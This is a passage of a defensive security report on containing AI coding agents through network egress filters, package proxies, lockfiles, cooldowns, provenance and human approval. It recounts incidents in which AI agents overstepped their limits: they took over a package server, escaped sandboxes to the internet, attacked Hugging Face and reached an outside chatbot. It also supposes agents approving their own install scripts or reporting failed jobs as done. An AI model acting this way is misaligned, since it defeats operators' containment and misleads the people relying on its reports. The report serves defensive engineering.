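*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models, describes a proxy that combines both kinds of rule. Each sandbox has its own ordered list of rules that allow or refuse requests by host, path and method, followed by presets for common registries. The proxy refuses everything else. Operators can change the policy while a sandbox is running, for example to allow wider access during setup. The paper notes that a policy has to suit the task as well as the host, because a registry may hold material that the operator wants to keep from the agent. In such cases, specific refusals come before the registry's general permission.

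Method and path rules require the proxy to decrypt traffic, so programs in the sandbox must accept a certificate made by the proxy in place of the website's. Some connections cannot work this way. For example, OpenShell has to leave a connection uninspected if the server demands the client's own certificate. The proxy also handles the contents of every inspected request, including any secrets, which makes it a more valuable target. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, avoids exposing the contents to the proxy by filtering by hostname, though this check is less thorough.

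A read-only rule does not stop all data from leaving, because even a download request sends the requested address to the server. A program can encode a little information in that address, though this is much slower than uploading a file.

Some operators may believe they are enforcing such rules when they are only recording violations. By default, OpenShell logs a forbidden request and lets it through. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode and switching to blocking later, because untested rules can break an agent's work. A sample policy in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* gives npm read-only access to its registry but omits the setting that blocks violations, so by the documented default, OpenShell would log an attempt to publish a package and allow it.

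### A permitted service that fails

Based on the OpenAI incident, GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that people who write an allowlist should ask what each entry can contact, as well as what data could leave through it, which they usually ask already. An agent that takes over a permitted service gains that service's connections. The same advice applies to build pipelines and any other system that runs untrusted code behind an allowlist.

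A small graph makes the argument concrete. Draw an arrow from one machine to another if the network rules let the first open a connection to the second:

```
agent  →  package proxy  →  public internet
```

Let *N*(*x*) be the set of destinations that machine *x* may contact. As long as every service works properly, the agent's reach is *N*(agent), which here contains only the package proxy. Now let *F* be the set of services that the agent has taken over, starting from those it can contact. Its reach becomes

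*R* = *N*(agent) ∪ *N*(*s*₁) ∪ *N*(*s*₂) ∪ …

for all the services *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on in *F*. If *F* contains the package proxy, *R* includes the whole internet. A single failure takes the agent from one machine to everything online, although nobody has changed the agent's own allowlist.

The operator cannot be sure that the package proxy has no flaws, but can decide which systems it can connect to. The table compares three proxies: one with open internet access, one limited to four registries (say, those for JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go), and one that serves only packages already stored on it.

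| Package proxy | Agent's reach while the proxy works | Agent's reach after taking over the proxy | What developers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | The proxy | The proxy and the whole internet | Nothing |
| Four registries | The proxy | The proxy and four registries | Packages and files hosted elsewhere |
| Stored packages only | The proxy | The proxy | Any package that staff have not added |

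With four registries, the agent would have to take over one of them as well to get any further. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 5% chance of taking over the proxy and then a 1% chance for each registry. With open access, its chance of reaching the wider internet is 5%. With four registries it is

0.05 × (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.2%,

or about 25 times lower. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. An agent that can break into one server is probably better than average at breaking into others, so the real advantage would be smaller.

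The registries are also worth protecting, because they accept uploads from the public and an agent that controlled the proxy could try to publish there. It also matters which registries the proxy allows. The presets in *Avalon-M1* and the allowlist in *Steerability via constraints* both include Hugging Face, which hosts models that many projects download. A proxy limited to a similar list could still have connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, the company they attacked.

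A separate firewall must limit which registries the proxy can reach. If the list of registries is only a setting in the proxy's software, an agent with administrator rights can change it and reopen the blocked connections.

A proxy that serves only stored packages needs another machine to fetch new ones, and the agent must have no connection to that machine. Of the three designs, this one limits the agent's reach the most, but it also causes the most delay, because developers have to wait for someone to add any new package they need. It suits high-risk tests better than everyday programming.

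The graph shows who can open a connection but not who can store files, so agents with permission to write to the proxy could exchange notes under any of the three designs. It also omits the connections that a real package proxy usually has to other machines inside the company, such as login servers and storage. The operator should add these to the graph.

GitLab makes three further recommendations:

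- Block any function of the proxy that a build client never uses, such as administration and the renewal of credentials.
- Monitor the proxy for unusual traffic. Ordinary installs are short, small and mostly successful, so long connections or repeated requests for missing packages stand out.
- Treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as though it were on the public internet.

Blocking unused functions would have closed the route OpenAI's agents used to become administrators in June. GitLab's account of the incident is less reliable than its advice, because it appeared two weeks before OpenAI's full report. GitLab describes an agent that escaped within an hour, but OpenAI's report showed that agents had been exploring the server since the spring.

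### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's plan for its research systems removes many of the network connections that its agents used. Workloads that run high-risk or untrusted code may no longer access the internet, either directly or through shared services, cloud systems or private network links, and OpenAI enforces this with technical controls. The only exception is a service that supplies cached internet content for specific purposes. Other research workloads may use this service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case.

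Two independent layers of network isolation protect the high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the larger group of machines around it. A flaw in the sandbox's controls should therefore not disable the outer ones. Further controls are meant to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits, which is the same precaution as putting a separate firewall around the package proxy.

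OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still contact, so that none of them offers an easier way around the boundary. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, which separate it from the host computer more strongly than ordinary containers do. The company is adding alarms for attempts to bypass the restrictions and for unusual amounts of outgoing data, and is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses.

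This design is much stronger than the one that failed, which relied on a single complex server to isolate many agents. But the cached internet service is still a connection out of the agents' environment, and in May 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet through WebCache, an earlier, similar service. OpenAI's August report describes much of the work as still in progress and gives no results from testing the finished system.

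A later incident suggests that covering every route is hard. According to *Tracekit Box*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by a path that its network filter did not cover. No attacker was involved. *Tracekit Box* does not mention whether that sandbox already had the new protections.

### How well the filters hold and what they cost

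There is little independent evidence on how well these filters withstand an agent that is trying to get past them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of work on running agents safely, found only one paper in its category for network egress control. That paper dealt with messages between agents and the information they disclose, which is a different question from whether an agent can break out through a package proxy.

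Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, but the allowlist proxy it built itself failed. Its open-source sandbox also had a serious bug. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the sandbox did not properly enforce network limits if the policy listed no permitted domains, so what should have been the strictest setting could let traffic out. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16, and GitLab requires at least version 0.0.20 for its agents. Operators should test that forbidden connections actually fail, because checking the policy file would not have revealed this bug.

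In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, with and without typical company restrictions. The strictest policy combined a network allowlist with mostly read-only files and tight limits on the agent's privileges. Under that policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

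These figures probably greatly overstate the effect of the network filter. Davidovich and colleagues also tested a milder policy that left the network open and only removed root access, the unlimited rights of a computer's administrator. The next table gives the results for two of the agents, with the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks.

| Agent | No restrictions | No root access | Strictest policy |
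|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9%, $13.28 | 56.6%, $14.25 | 53.9%, $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0%, $46.20 | 73.0%, $81.59 | 74.9%, $123.49 |

Losing root access accounts for 15.3 of the 18.0 points that Luna lost. The network allowlist and the other additions account for the remaining 2.7. Grok's success rate was slightly higher under the strictest policy than without root access, probably by chance, but its cost rose by about half between those two policies. For these agents, the filter seems to have made little difference to success but may have made the work more expensive. The study cannot separate the effect of the network limits from that of the file and privilege limits, and three runs per task are too few to rule out chance.

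The strictest policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible because it forbade something each task required. Most of the failures added by the restrictions were runs that ran out of time or ended in a wrong answer, rather than runs that stopped early. The agents were not told about the restrictions, so they found out only when a command failed.

OpenAI's experience suggests that this is a security problem as well as an expense, since its agents began misusing the package server when they could not complete their tasks. Some filters therefore explain their refusals. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* refuses a forbidden request immediately and gives the reason, so the program does not wait for a connection that will never open. Claude Code also tells the agent which host it blocked. A clear refusal makes it easier for an agent to report the obstacle and stop, but a persistent agent can use the same information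 to look for a way around the block.

Filters can also save users work. Anthropic says that its sandbox, which limits file and network access, reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% because commands inside the boundary no longer needed individual approval. Users rarely refuse a prompt, so a boundary enforced by the operating system probably protects them better than most of the prompts it replaced.

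## Checks on packages before an agent may install them

An egress filter has to let an agent's machine reach a registry or a package proxy, so a malicious package can arrive over a permitted connection. Stopping it requires a check on the package itself. Several such checks, or gates, already exist, but most rely on the cooperation of whoever runs the installation. An agent that is following planted instructions, or trying to get past a failed build, may remove a check that blocks it.

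Where a check runs therefore matters as much as what it checks for. A package manager setting is easy to add, but an agent that can run the package manager can usually override it. npm gives priority to the command line, then to environment variables, then to the project's settings file, and then to the user's own. According to npm's *Config*, a source higher in this order can always relax a rule from a lower one. If a developer sets a minimum age for packages in a personal settings file, the settings file in a project downloaded from a stranger can remove it. uv, Astral's Python package manager, also lets users switch off a minimum age from the command line or a higher-priority file.

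A package check is harder to bypass when it runs on a server that the agent cannot administer, as long as the agent has no other source of packages.

| Gate | What it checks | Where it usually runs | Could an agent skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | The package's name or registry | Agent settings or package proxy | Yes in settings it can edit; no if the proxy is its only source |
| Lockfile | Exact versions and file checksums | Project folder and build pipeline | It can rewrite the file, but a pipeline can refuse the change |
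| Cooldown | Time since publication | Package manager or proxy | Usually, if it runs in the package manager |
| Disabled install scripts | Whether a package may run code during installation | Package manager | Usually, by approving the script itself |
| Provenance check | Which source code and build system produced the package | Package manager | Usually, and the check is often off already |
| Package firewall | Known malware, vulnerabilities and company rules | Package proxy | Only if it can reach another source |
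| Human approval | Whatever the reviewer looks at | Agent's application or pull request | Not if it lacks permission to merge its own work |

### Approved lists and lockfiles

An approved list names the packages or registries that an agent may use. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package management, notes that companies already restrict registries in their build pipelines to prevent dependency confusion, and recommends doing the same for agents. A list of packages also stops an agent from installing a package whose name it invented, because nobody will have approved a package that does not exist. It does not stop a malicious version of an approved package. For example, Nx would have been on many companies' lists when attackers published malicious versions of it.

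An agent can ignore a list of approved packages that appears only in its instructions. A package proxy can enforce the list, but developers then have to wait whenever they need something new. Nesbitt also suggests a looser rule that rejects packages below a certain age or popularity and sends other new names to a person for review.

A list can also limit which versions of a package an agent may install. This worked well in tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, but it may not work as well for agents on a real project.

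A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, with a checksum of each file. The package manager can then refuse to install anything that differs. PyPI's April 2026 report on attacks against LiteLLM and Telnyx warns that a plain list of versions is not a lockfile, because it has no checksums.

Nesbitt recommends that an agent install exactly what the lockfile contains and never regenerate it unless asked. If the task needs a new package, the agent should propose the change to the lockfile and wait for a review. An agent can edit the lockfile itself, so the build pipeline has to enforce this rule by installing only from a reviewed version. pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, adds some protection because by default it rechecks the packages in an existing lockfile against its age and trust rules.

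A lockfile protects a project from later releases, but it doesn't help with the initial choice and keeps a bad one in place until somebody updates the lockfile. Nesbitt worries about packages that an agent added for a one-off task six months ago and nobody has checked since.

These checks also miss packages that come from outside a registry. npm 12 refuses dependencies from Git repositories and outside web addresses by default. uv does not apply its minimum package age to Git dependencies, so a company that relies on that minimum needs a separate rule for them.

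### Install scripts and the current defaults

The four main package managers for JavaScript and Python have quite different defaults. The table follows their own documentation.

| Package manager | Code from packages during installation | Minimum age of a new version |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Skips dependencies' install scripts unless approved, with a warning | None |
| pnpm | Blocks dependencies' install scripts unless approved; an unreviewed script makes the installation fail | 1 day, with exceptions |
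| pip | Builds source packages, which can run their authors' code | None; available as an option |
| uv | Builds source packages, which can run their authors' code | None; available as an option |

The blogger Stéphane Robert checked npm's registry and found that pnpm began blocking install scripts by default in January 2025, eighteen months before npm. Both tools let a project approve the scripts it needs, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains how to list the affected packages before upgrading. npm 12 also blocks the automatic compilation of some components. Socket reports that attackers in the Miasma campaign had used automatic compilation to run code from packages without install scripts.

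npm's milder response is convenient, but it can leave an agent with a package that installed and doesn't work. pnpm's error is clearer. In either case the approval is an entry in a project file, which an agent with write access may be able to add. According to pnpm's *Build Settings*, pnpm even adds the unreviewed package to that file, with a placeholder for someone to change to yes or no. An unattended agent might fill in the placeholder to get the build working.

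By default, npm's approval command records a package's version as well as its name, so a later version with a malicious script would need a new approval. In pnpm, an approval that gives only the name also covers future versions. npm's default is therefore safer if an attacker takes over a package a team has already approved.

Python packages often come as wheels, prebuilt files that the package manager only has to unpack. Others come as source code, and building them can run code their authors wrote. pip has an option to refuse source packages, and Astral's *Settings* describes a similar one for uv. Packages without a suitable wheel then fail to install, which is probably why neither tool turns the option on by default.

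Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the node-ipc attackers, because their code ran only when a program loaded the package. A package can also influence an agent without running any code. Some packages now include skills for agents, and since version 12.11 pnpm has required approval before it links those skills into an agent's folders. This is one of the few checks designed with agents in mind.

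### Cooldowns and two attacks on PyPI

A cooldown protects users only if somebody discovers a malicious release before the waiting period ends. PyPI's report describes two attacks that can be used to test whether this happens. LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models, and Telnyx, a package for a communications service, were established projects. Attackers published malicious versions of them after a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, exposed the projects' publishing credentials. The malware collected credentials and files and sent them to the attackers.

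| Stage | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Upload to quarantine | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

A strictly enforced cooldown keeps out a malicious release if the cooldown is longer than the time from upload to quarantine. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx release 3.7 hours after upload, which was 20.3 hours before a team with a one-day cooldown could have installed it. For LiteLLM, the margin was about 21.5 hours.

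The malicious LiteLLM versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in those two and a half hours, or about 780 times a minute. As with Cline, this is not a count of compromised machines. The package normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs fetched the latest version rather than one fixed in advance. Lockfiles would have protected the others.

The risk from such a short attack depends mainly on how often a machine installs new versions. If a developer installed the latest Telnyx once at a random time that week, the chance of getting the malicious release was 3.7 hours out of 168, or about 2.2%. A build pipeline that fetched the latest version every hour would certainly have got it. Agents and pipelines that install packages often and automatically therefore benefit most from a cooldown.

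A one-day cooldown is enough for these two cases, as it was for Nx and Cline, but other attacks have lasted longer. According to a review by William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, seven days would have been long enough to avoid eight of ten prominent attacks (InfoQ, 2026). The review covers only attacks that somebody discovered, so it probably leaves out some that stayed hidden for longer. PyPI's examples use three days, and Nesbitt suggests one to three days for agents.

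pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* justifies its one-day default by stating that registries remove most malicious releases within an hour. Neither PyPI case was that quick, though a day still leaves a comfortable margin. The default also has a gap. If no version within the requested range is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one, so a project or an agent that asks for one specific new version may still get it. Teams can close the gap by setting the minimum age themselves, because pnpm then refuses to make the exception unless told otherwise.

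Willison lists seven package managers that added or improved a cooldown option between September 2025 and February 2026. Of the four in the table, only pnpm enables a cooldown by default, so an agent using npm, pip or uv with default settings can install a package minutes after it is published.

### The cost in delayed security fixes

A package manager can't easily use a release's age to distinguish a malicious release from an urgent fix. With a one-day cooldown, a team normally waits a day for a fix, even if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The harm from this delay is hard to compare with the cooldown's benefit because the harm depends on how quickly attackers use newly published flaws against that team.

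*How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project whose rule against installing packages less than a day old hindered an urgent security response until the team exempted the packages it needed. If npm's minimum age blocks a security fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and reports failure. An agent that ignores the warning could leave the flaw in place and report the job as done.

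PyPI's report recommends combining a cooldown, or waiting period, with a vulnerability scanner. It notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip their own cooldowns for security fixes by default. But the package manager may still apply its own cooldown to those fixes. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes Dependabot updates that failed in a build pipeline after an upgrade to pnpm 11, because pnpm rejected an indirect dependency that was about four and a half hours old. Since pnpm was checking an existing lockfile, it did not fall back to accepting a newer version.

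An exemption for security fixes is a weakness if the agent decides which releases qualify. An attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, and the agent may believe it. It is safer to base exemptions on a vulnerability database or a person's decision, and to limit each one to a single version. pnpm can exempt specific versions, but npm exempts packages by name, so a team using npm should remove the exemption once it has installed the fix.

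### If everybody waits

When pnpm made its cooldown the default, InfoQ reported that developers were debating whether a waiting period would help people find malware. Some worried that if nobody installs a new release on its first day, nobody will notice that it is malicious before everyone installs it on the second day.

Registries don't depend on victims to find malware. Much of the detection comes from companies and researchers who examine new packages on purpose, and they have no reason to observe a cooldown. PyPI works with researchers who scan its uploads regularly, and reports from its most trusted contributors triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. Security companies also caught the bad Cline release and installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package to check it.

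The LiteLLM case strengthens the objection. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. If downloads came at an even rate, there had been about 62,000 by then. Some of those users may have found the malware because they had installed it, and a universal cooldown would have removed that source of reports.

However, slower detection would do less harm, because fewer machines would be installing the release in the meantime. Malware that scanners missed would reach most users a day after release instead of immediately. Teams can also choose different periods, so those that wait one day would give some warning to those that wait a week. PyPI's report predates pnpm's default and concerns a different registry, so it cannot show whether widespread cooldowns slow detection. The objection seems a better argument for funding scanners than for going without a cooldown.

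### Provenance and trusted publishing

Provenance lets a user check where a package came from. With trusted publishing, a project's build pipeline publishes releases to the registry using credentials that expire quickly, so there is no long-lived token to steal. npm introduced it in July 2025. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that once a project set it up, npm would accept releases only from the workflow the project had authorised. The Cline case showed that projects must also turn off publishing with ordinary tokens.

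A missing provenance record can be a useful warning sign, as it was for Nx and Cline. pnpm has a rule that refuses a release if an earlier one had stronger evidence of its origin. The rule would probably have blocked the malicious releases of both packages for pnpm users, but it is off by default. Requiring provenance for every package would exclude many harmless ones, since npm cannot provide it for packages built from private source code.

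A valid provenance record is weak evidence that a package is safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, published on 28 August 2026, describes a malicious release of a JavaScript package that collected cloud credentials and spread through npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry. The release carried valid npm provenance, so a user who checked only for that would have accepted it.

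On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's name on npm, according to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. They had compromised a maintainer's account and added a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches of the project. npm's trusted publishing accepted the packages. Their provenance records were valid and correctly identified the build system, even though the attackers controlled what it built.

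Trusted publishing has also had a flaw. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom Security's finding that npm identified a trusted project by its GitHub repository's name rather than its permanent ID. Because a name can pass to a different owner, attackers could have taken over more than 1,500 packages without stealing credentials. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report.

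That figure counts exposed packages, not attacks. The packages had a little over 10 million downloads in total, fewer than LiteLLM has in a normal week, so most were probably little used. But the flaw was in the system many users rely on to recognise a legitimate publisher, and carefully checking an individual package might not have revealed it.

Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) argues that trusted publishing does not protect against an attacker who deceives a maintainer, as in the Axios case. The Red Hat case supports this, because the attackers acted through a real maintainer's account. Trusted publishing is still worth having because it removes a common target. A cooldown is a useful complement because it does not depend on who published the release.

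### Package firewalls and Agent Package Resolution

A package firewall checks each requested package against a company's rules before passing it on. JFrog's Curation does this on an Artifactory server. JFrog's *Coding Agents Just Reopened Your Software Supply Chain Blind Spot* argues that agents bypass such checks because they normally download packages straight from public registries. Its proposed remedy is Agent Package Resolution, a preview feature for Claude Code and Cursor with three layers:

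1. At the start of a session, a plugin gives the agent the address of the company's server for each kind of package the company wants to control.
2. A one-time setup points the package managers at the same server, so that indirect installs go there as well.
3. Curation applies the company's rules on the server.

JFrog says that each layer enforces the rules independently, and that the third still applies if an agent ignores the first or a developer bypasses the second. But the third layer only checks requests that reach Artifactory, so an agent with open internet access can avoid it by installing directly from npm. The first two layers make it convenient to install through Artifactory, but an egress filter that blocks the public registries is needed to make that the only route. JFrog's Package Traffic Controller, which redirects direct downloads to Artifactory, could help.

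The feature also does not apply to package types that the company has not chosen to control. If a company covers JavaScript and Python but not Rust, agents can still install Rust packages without these checks.

The design is sensible, but JFrog reports no trial of it with agents, so the only support for its effectiveness is the vendor's own claims. The announcement also overstates how often models invent package names, because its figure of nearly 20% matches an outdated result from Spracklen and colleagues. In the field, Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages that the npm flaw had left open to takeover. Adebayo does not report that the package was malicious, so this is weak evidence that the gate stopped an attack.

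If Agent Package Resolution works as intended, a company regains its screening and a record of what each agent installed. But Artifactory becomes more important to protect, because every agent must be able to reach it and every installation depends on it. OpenAI's agents took over such a server through flaws that its operator did not know about. An attacker who controlled the server could turn off the screening or give many agents a false package at once. Lockfiles offer some protection, because their checksums would expose a changed file for any version the project already uses.

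Routing installs through another server can also weaken a cooldown. By default, pnpm skips the age check if the server does not report publication dates, and according to its documentation, some private registries and mirrors omit them. uv treats packages without dates as unavailable, which is safer but will break installs. A company that uses a proxy should check that the proxy passes on the dates, or apply the cooldown on the proxy, where agents cannot switch it off.

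### Separating installation from execution

Any of these checks can miss a malicious package. Nesbitt therefore recommends dividing an agent's work into phases, so that one that gets through can do less harm.

In the installation phase, a restricted environment fetches packages and checks them against the lockfile or an approved list. It can reach the registry, but it contains no credentials, private keys or other secrets. In the execution phase, the agent works in a second sandbox, which is built from the installed packages and has no general network access. The agent receives only the short-lived credentials its task requires. If it later needs another package, it has to go back to the installation phase.

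This arrangement separates the elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. A malicious install script has a network connection but little to steal, while code that runs later may be able to read private source code but has no easy way to send it out. Late warnings, like those in the study of misleading setup files, would still be useful because the script would not yet have had access to anything valuable.

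OpenAI's cloud version of Codex comes close to this design, but its setup phase can contain the customer's secrets, which Nesbitt would keep out. Keeping secrets out is harder with private packages because downloading them requires a credential. A proxy can supply the credential without revealing it to the sandbox, as Claude Code's masking does.

Even with separation, malicious code in a package could alter the program the agent is writing, and that program may later run somewhere with more access. Developers also lose some convenience. Nesbitt argues that agents can tolerate such inconvenience better than people can. This is plausible for a delay of a few seconds but less clear for a refusal, since OpenAI's agents began to misuse the package server when they could not complete their tasks. Nesbitt gives engineering advice without measurements of how agents behave when it is followed.

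### Asking a person to approve new packages

A human reviewer can catch things that automatic rules miss. Nesbitt gives the example of an agent that installs a cryptography package while fixing the appearance of a web page. The package might pass every automatic check, but the reviewer would ask why the job needs it.

Having a person approve every install is difficult because there are so many. Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, not counting indirect dependencies. At 350 installs a month, someone who works 22 days would have to approve about 16 a day. Bloom's figures come from its own customers. It also reports two to three direct installs a day on developers' machines, which fits the monthly total only if that count applies to each agent separately. But even far fewer approvals would add to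 approval fatigue.

Reviewing lockfile changes would reduce the number of decisions, because a reviewer would see only the packages that remain in the finished work. The review must happen before a pipeline with valuable credentials installs the packages, and the agent must not be able to approve its own change. Packages that the agent installs and then discards would not appear in this review, so the sandbox still has to contain any harm they do.

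Logs can help reviewers choose where to look. Nesbitt suggests recording every package an agent requests and stopping the task if the agent installs a version that differs from the one in the lockfile. Failed requests are also worth recording because they may reveal invented package names.

npm is adding human approval at the publishing end too. Some of its tokens let automated systems publish without two-factor authentication, and these are valuable to worms. GitHub expects to remove their power to publish directly around January 2027. After that, such a token will be able to submit a release, but the package will become public only when a person approves it with a second factor. This should make stolen tokens much less useful for spreading malware. It will not stop releases through trusted publishing, the route that the Red Hat attackers used, unless the project also requires a person to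 approve those.
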